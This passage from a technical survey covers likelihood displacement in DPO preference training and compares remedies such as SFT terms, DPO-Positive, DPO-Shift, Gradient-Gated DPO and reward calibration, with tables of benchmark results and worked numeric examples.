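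| Training | Win rate, Mistral-7B | Win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate, OLMo-7B | Accuracy, Mistral-7B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | 80.7 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 53.2 | 37.7 | 59.1 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 | 72.7 | 61.9 | 67.0 |

Both remedies gave lower win rates and lower preference accuracy than DPO on every model. With the SFT term, Llama ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. That could happen if the term was strong enough to make dispreferred responses more likely along with preferred ones, as in the example where $s$ exceeds 3.

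The remedies did better on tests of knowledge and common sense. DPO lowered the average score on seven such tests by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while DPO-Positive raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The SFT term raised it by 3.9 points in Mistral and 0.5 in Llama but lowered it by 4.9 in OLMo. DPO-Positive protected general abilities most consistently, but in these runs it also removed DPO's improvement in conversation.

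Pang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. Its win rate was 3.7% before preference training and 9.4% after DPO, but only 4.3% after DPO with an SFT term and 4.5% after DPO-Positive. They took the DPO model from an earlier project but trained the other two themselves, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap.

The quality of the preferred responses is a likely reason for these results. An SFT term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, which can be better than its rival without being worth imitating. When Pang and colleagues used only SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, the win rate was 0.3%.

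SFT was more useful when they limited it to pairs with similar quality ratings. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with clearly different ratings and then SFT to the preferred responses in the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings. Its win rate was 14.4%. When they extended the SFT stage to about 30,700 pairs, the win rate fell to 3.8%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, N-DPO kept the probability of preferred responses roughly constant while also raising the win rate to 25.0%, compared with 21.7% for DPO. It also beat DPO on the other two models. Unlike DPO, N-DPO averages log-probabilities over tokens throughout the loss, but Im and colleagues report that keeping the averaging and removing the penalty gave worse results.

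They also found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. In Llama, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically about 10. A fall of 10 on one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write nearly all the rest of it. The total log-probability can therefore exaggerate the damage, and a remedy that restores the total by raising every token's log-probability may change far more than it needs to.

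UltraFeedback consists mostly of general requests with many acceptable answers. Yuan and colleagues argue that keeping the preferred response's probability from falling matters more when that response is close to ideal, such as a correct mathematical solution or an answer from a stronger model. Refusals of dangerous requests may be another case, because an SFT term prevented the drop in refusal rates on SORRY-Bench, although filtering the pairs worked better.

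## Regularizers that limit the push on the rejected answer

SFT terms and DPO-Positive counter displacement by pushing harder for the preferred response. Other remedies weaken the push against the dispreferred response, or rebalance the two pushes. Some of these remedies stop preferred responses from losing probability, but dispreferred responses then usually lose less probability. The experiments on three of them, DPO-Shift, Gradient-Gated DPO and reward calibration, didn't test whether the trained models refuse harmful requests.

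### How hard each loss pushes

An update against a bad answer is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight that depends on the loss. Suppose a bad answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.01, and training lowers each token's log-probability by 0.5, so the answer's log-probability falls by 50. The table shows the weights before and after this fall, with $\beta = 0.1$. In the table, $p$ is a token's current probability, $r$ is the answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $m$ is the margin. DPO's weight is scaled to start at 1, like NPO's.

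| Loss | Weight | At the start | After the fall, preferred response unchanged | After the fall, preferred response down by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | $p/(1-p)$ | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| NPO | $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ | 1 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| DPO | $2\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 1 | 0.013 | 0.54 |

Only unlikelihood training starts gently, because only its weight depends on how likely the bad answer is now.

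The weight DPO gives each update depends on the margin between the preferred and dispreferred responses, not on the dispreferred response's own probability. DPO therefore starts at full strength even against an answer the model would almost never write. If the preferred response's probability falls too, the margin grows slowly and the push stays strong, so this displacement helps prolong the updates that cause it.

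Some preference losses avoid this by giving each response its own term. Chen and colleagues compare 13 losses, including DIL-BCE:

$$\log(1+e^{-u^+})+\log(1+e^{u^-})$$

Here $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference model. The second term is half the NPO loss with $\beta$ set to 1, so the push against the dispreferred response fades as that response becomes less likely, whatever happens to the preferred one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DIL-BCE usually lowered the probability of the dispreferred response without lowering that of the preferred one. Separate terms don't guarantee this result, since DDRO, another loss of this kind, didn't achieve it on Pythia-2.8B.

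### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred response's term by a constant $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[u^+-k\,u^-\right]\right)$$

In the gradients, $k$ scales down only the push against the dispreferred response. For a small step, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-k\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right)$$

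$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-k\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

In the earlier example, the squared norms were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5. Ordinary DPO changes the preferred response by −1 and the dispreferred one by −4, in units of $C$. The preferred response stops falling when $k$ is 0.8, but the dispreferred one then falls by only 2.2. When $k$ is below 0.56, the dispreferred response becomes more likely.

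Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for one step whenever the inner product is positive but smaller than $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$. They measured the gradients of a Llama-3-8B model on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so a lower $k$ would help the preferred responses in those pairs. A lower $k$ would slow the margin's growth for 81.7% of the pairs.

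A smaller $k$ also makes the weight fade later, because it shrinks the quantity inside $\sigma$. If the dispreferred response has fallen by 50 and the preferred one hasn't changed, DPO's unscaled weight is 0.0067. In DPO-Shift with $k$ at 0.8, the weight is 0.018, and the push against the dispreferred response is 0.8 times that, or 0.014, about twice DPO's. DPO-Shift always weakens that push relative to the push for the preferred response, but it can make it stronger than DPO's in absolute terms.

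Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and a second preference dataset, Capybara. As the theory predicts, smaller values of $k$ left preferred responses more likely but lowered the share of test pairs with a positive margin. On UltraFeedback, a $k$ of 0.95 gave the preferred test responses a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, a difference of about 1.4 in log-probability per token. With a $k$ of 1.05, which strengthens the negative push by only 5%, Llama-3-8B soon wrote unreadable text.

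The effect on answer quality is much less clear. The table gives MT-Bench scores for some of the settings, all trained on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $k$ = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $k$ = 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| $k$ = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $k$ = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $k$ = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $k$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

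Of the ten constant values of $k$ that Yang and colleagues tried, three beat DPO on Llama and none did on Qwen. Of the six schedules they tried that changed $k$ during training, four beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen. With 16 settings compared against a single DPO run, a few would probably score higher by chance. The low values of $k$ clearly did worse.

### Gradient-Gated DPO

A constant $k$ weakens the push against every dispreferred response, including likely ones that the model should still learn to avoid. Gradient-Gated DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, uses the same loss but calculates a separate $k$ for each pair at every step:

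$$k=\sigma\left(\alpha(s-\tau)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities under the current model. The threshold $\tau$ sets where the push begins to weaken, and $\alpha$ sets how abruptly. With the defaults $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$, $k$ is almost 1 when $s$ is 0.37, 0.88 when $s$ is 0.14 and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. The optimizer treats $k$ as a constant, so training can't lower the loss by changing $k$.

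An average can hide a few very unlikely tokens, so a second version of the gate sets $s$ to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities. Its default threshold is 0.005. Because probabilities can't be negative, $k$ can't fall below $\sigma(-\alpha\tau)$, which is 0.007 for the first version but 0.44 for the second.

The gate also preserves the push toward the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response has fallen by 5 and the dispreferred one by 50, and $k$ is 0.075. DPO would give both responses a weight of 0.011. With the gate, the weight is 0.53 for the preferred response and 0.04 for the dispreferred one. Once the gate has nearly closed, training mostly raises the preferred response, much as SFT does. SFT terms lowered win rates in Im and colleagues' comparison, so this similarity is a reason to test Gradient-Gated DPO on answer quality as well as on probabilities.

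The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The unrelated texts include answers to other prompts and strings of shuffled words. The comparison also includes IPO (the fixed-gap loss) and Cal-DPO, which adds squared penalties that pull $u^+$ towards +5 and $u^-$ towards −5.

| Training | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
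| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate on average probability | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate on unlikely tokens | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Both gates stopped the likelihood of preferred responses from falling and greatly reduced the fall for unrelated texts. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, so limiting how far the likelihood of the dispreferred response falls may matter more than the method used.

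DPO-Shift barely helped here, but Mouiche and Bahi don't report the $k$ they used. Yang and colleagues recommend a $k$ close to 1, whereas the gates averaged around 0.6 to 0.7 in related runs. A run with a constant $k$ of about 0.65 would show whether weakening the push selectively works better than weakening it equally on every pair.

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the comparison with DPO on Qwen-0.5B, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, and on UltraFeedback. With the gate, preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest difference was for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, at −7.33 with DPO and +11.82 with the gate.

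The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a separate set of runs on Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH, which the paper describes as having the same training budget, DPO lowered preferred responses by 4.84 instead of 11.90. The gate again reversed the fall, but the paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

### Reward calibration and the disentanglement band

The right balance between the two pushes depends on the gradients, which differ between pairs and change during training. Let $a$ be the weight on the preferred response's gradient divided by the weight on the dispreferred one's. It is 1 in DPO and $1/k$ in DPO-Shift. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is the inner product divided by the product of their lengths. When $c$ is positive, Chen and colleagues show that a small step doesn't lower the preferred response or raise the dispreferred one if

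$$c\,\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}\;\le\; a\;\le\;\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the example, the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and $c$ is 0.83, which gives the earlier range of 1.25 to 1.8. If $c$ were 0.99, the band would run only from about 1.49 to 1.52.

Reward calibration targets $a=\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$, the midpoint between the two edges on a logarithmic scale. It multiplies the push on the preferred response by the square root of the factor by which the ratio must change, and divides the push on the dispreferred response by the same number. In the example, DPO's ratio has to rise from 1 to 1.5, so the pushes are multiplied by 1.22 and 0.82. The preferred response then changes by +0.8 instead of −1, and the dispreferred one by −1.2 instead of −4. The gap between them grows by 2.0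 instead of 3.

Measuring the full gradients of both responses at every step would take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues therefore use only the gradients of the output layer, or of the last adapter layers when they train a small set of added parameters. They also smooth the measurements over many steps. In a check on Mistral-7B, these shortcuts gave a band similar to the one from the full gradients.

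With calibration, the likelihood of preferred responses more often held steady or rose while that of dispreferred responses fell. This happened with several losses on models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. But the band describes only one moment in training. When Chen and colleagues calibrated a loss with an SFT term on Mistral-7B, both likelihoods still fell together for short periods.

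Chen and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and then measured abilities the training didn't target. The table gives DPO's average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and science, plus mathematics for the two larger models.

| Model | DPO | DPO with reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Mistral-7B, one epoch | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, two epochs | 36.8 | 36.9 |
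| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 45.3 |

The 12-point gain on Mistral-7B is misleading because the one-epoch score for DPO without calibration is an outlier. The untrained model scored 36.1, and DPO without calibration scored 36.8 after two epochs. In the one-epoch runs, DPO and DDRO had identical scores on three of the six tests (11.66, 29.12 and 22.70), even though their losses are quite different. That could happen if both models always chose the same answer option, because of either a collapse or a fault in the evaluation. A complete collapse is unlikely because DPO's score on school mathematics was normal. Without the outlier, calibration improved the DPO scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

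### Normalized gradients and token masks

Yuan and colleagues had earlier proposed dividing each gradient by its own length:

$$\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert}-\frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}$$

For DPO on a single pair, this update points in the same direction as reward calibration without smoothing, but with a different step length. The change in the preferred response is proportional to $\lVert g^+\rVert(1-c)$, which can't be negative, and the change in the dispreferred one to $-\lVert g^-\rVert(1-c)$, which can't be positive. These signs hold for small steps on one pair, but updates from other pairs can still make the preferred response less likely. If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, as they might for two similar refusals, both changes are close to zero, so the model learns little from the pair but the update also does little damage.

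SimPO, a loss that divides each log-probability by the response's length, is an approximation that takes little computation. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the dispreferred one has 150, SimPO gives the preferred gradient 1.5 times as much weight as the dispreferred one. But length is only a rough guide to the size of a gradient. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO on TL;DR, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses.

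Their other proposal removes from the loss the shared tokens that make the gradients similar. For "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and its negative counterpart, a loss that compares only "Positive" with "Negative" would avoid most of the interference.

To find such contrasting words automatically, they suggest giving every token a learned score. The loss includes only the tokens whose scores exceed a threshold, and adds a penalty for each token it includes:

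$$-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{i\in S^+}u^+_i-\sum_{i\in S^-}u^-_i\right)+\lambda\left(|S^+|+|S^-|\right)$$

Here $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sets of included tokens, $u_i$ is the change in one token's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for including another token. Minimising the loss selects the tokens that enlarge the margin most, and these may be rare tokens in the dispreferred response whose log-probabilities fall quickly. The mask could then remove the shared words but keep the updates that cause the strongest squeezing. Yuan and colleagues did not test either proposal.

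### Sharpness-aware minimization in logit space

Sharpness-aware minimization takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point. In logit space, this weakens negative updates most where the squeezing effect is strongest.

A step of size 1 against token $a$ changes the logits by a vector $v$, whose entry is $-(1-p_a)$ for token $a$ and the token's own probability for every other token. After a small step of size $\eta$, the next push is approximately $(I+\eta H)v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ describes how the probabilities respond to changes in the logits. Along a direction in which $H$ has curvature $h$, the push grows by a factor of $1+\eta h$, so it grows fastest in high-curvature directions, where a small change in the logits changes the probabilities most. Squeezing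 reinforces itself in this way because the top token's logit rises in proportion to its probability, which makes the next rise larger.

If sharpness-aware minimization first moves the logits by a distance $\rho$, it multiplies the push in a direction with curvature $h$ by about $1-\rho h/\lVert v\rVert$, so the push weakens most where curvature is highest. For an update that raises a token's probability, the minus sign becomes a plus and the push gets stronger.

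In the four-token example, an ordinary step against the 0.01 token raises the top token from 0.70 to 0.803. With $\rho$ at 1, the method first moves to a point where the four probabilities are 0.590, 0.253, 0.124 and 0.033. A step using the gradient from that point raises the top token only to 0.777, while the penalized token still falls to 0.002. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the top token reaches 0.800, so a small $\rho$ makes little difference to any single step.

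The full method needs a second gradient computation at every step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. A version that uses less compute moves only the output layer. The hidden embeddings then stay the same, so only the final layer has to run again.

### Comparing the remedies

The table summarizes the evidence for the three methods whose experiments appear above.

| Method | Does the preferred response stop falling? | Are other abilities preserved? | Does the dispreferred response stay suppressed? |
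|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Shift | Falls less, by an amount that varies greatly | MT-Bench close to DPO when $k$ is near 1 | Usually less than with DPO |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | Yes, in all eight combinations | Not tested | Much less than with DPO |
| Reward calibration | More often than with DPO | Benchmark scores similar or slightly higher | Usually still falls |

Reward calibration has the best evidence about effects on other abilities, because Chen and colleagues used tests unrelated to the training data. Mouiche and Bahi's measurements on unrelated texts can't replace such tests, because assigning a higher probability to shuffled words doesn't make a model more useful, and a skill could worsen even if the average over these texts hardly changed.

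Whether a smaller fall in the dispreferred response is an improvement depends on the aim of training. Mouiche and Bahi count it as one, which is reasonable when that response is merely the worse of two acceptable answers, but safety training aims to produce the fall. On Anthropic-HH, the gate on unlikely tokens reduced the fall from 10.45 to 0.77 in Qwen1.5-7B. In LLaMA-7B, the dispreferred responses fell by 0.88 with DPO but rose by 0.08 with the gate. Mouiche and Bahi suggest that the push for the preferred response raised them, because the gradients of the two responses are similar.

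The gate could also weaken the push too much when a harmful answer has a likely opening. Suppose the first five tokens of the answer have a probability of 0.8 each and the other 95 have 0.05. The average is then 0.057 and $k$ is about 0.1, so the gate weakens the push against the opening as much as the push against the rest. If the preferred refusal starts with a different word, raising that word's probability still makes the harmful opening less likely, but a separate gate for each token would preserve more of the direct push against the opening.

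Some of the reported results are only win rates, which can't be used to answer any of the three questions. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a judge model was given an answer from each method along with the dataset's reference answer. DPO-Shift beat DPO when $k$ was close to 1, but the judge partly rewarded similarity to the reference answer, and making the preferred response more probable would tend to increase that similarity. Chen and colleagues report a 70.6% win rate on AlpacaEval for calibrated DPO on Pythia-2.8B. This suggests that the model's answers to ordinary requests improved, but it doesn't show whether the model would give a harmful answer to a harmful request.

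Mouiche and Bahi's win rates are weaker evidence. They range from 52.0% to 68.7%, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, judged in two runs. Neither percentage equals a whole number of wins out of 30 or 60. Both the gated and ungated models often wrote repetitive answers, and the judge was told to choose the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer.

All three methods need little extra computation. DPO-Shift adds one multiplication, and the gate lengthens training by less than 5%. Reward calibration added about 3% on average for Mistral-7B, where only adapter layers were trained, and 18% for Pythia-410M, where all parameters were trained.

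The tuning is likely to take more work. The best $k$ in DPO-Shift differed between Llama and Qwen. The gate's results hardly depended on $\alpha$, but its threshold has to suit the model and the data. When Mouiche and Bahi ran SFT on both responses first and then used a threshold of 0.03, the gate hardly activated on Pythia-410M, and the preferred responses fell by 5.42. Reward calibration needs less tuning because it measures the balance during training. Varying how strongly it smooths those measurements barely changed Pythia-2.8B's benchmark scores.
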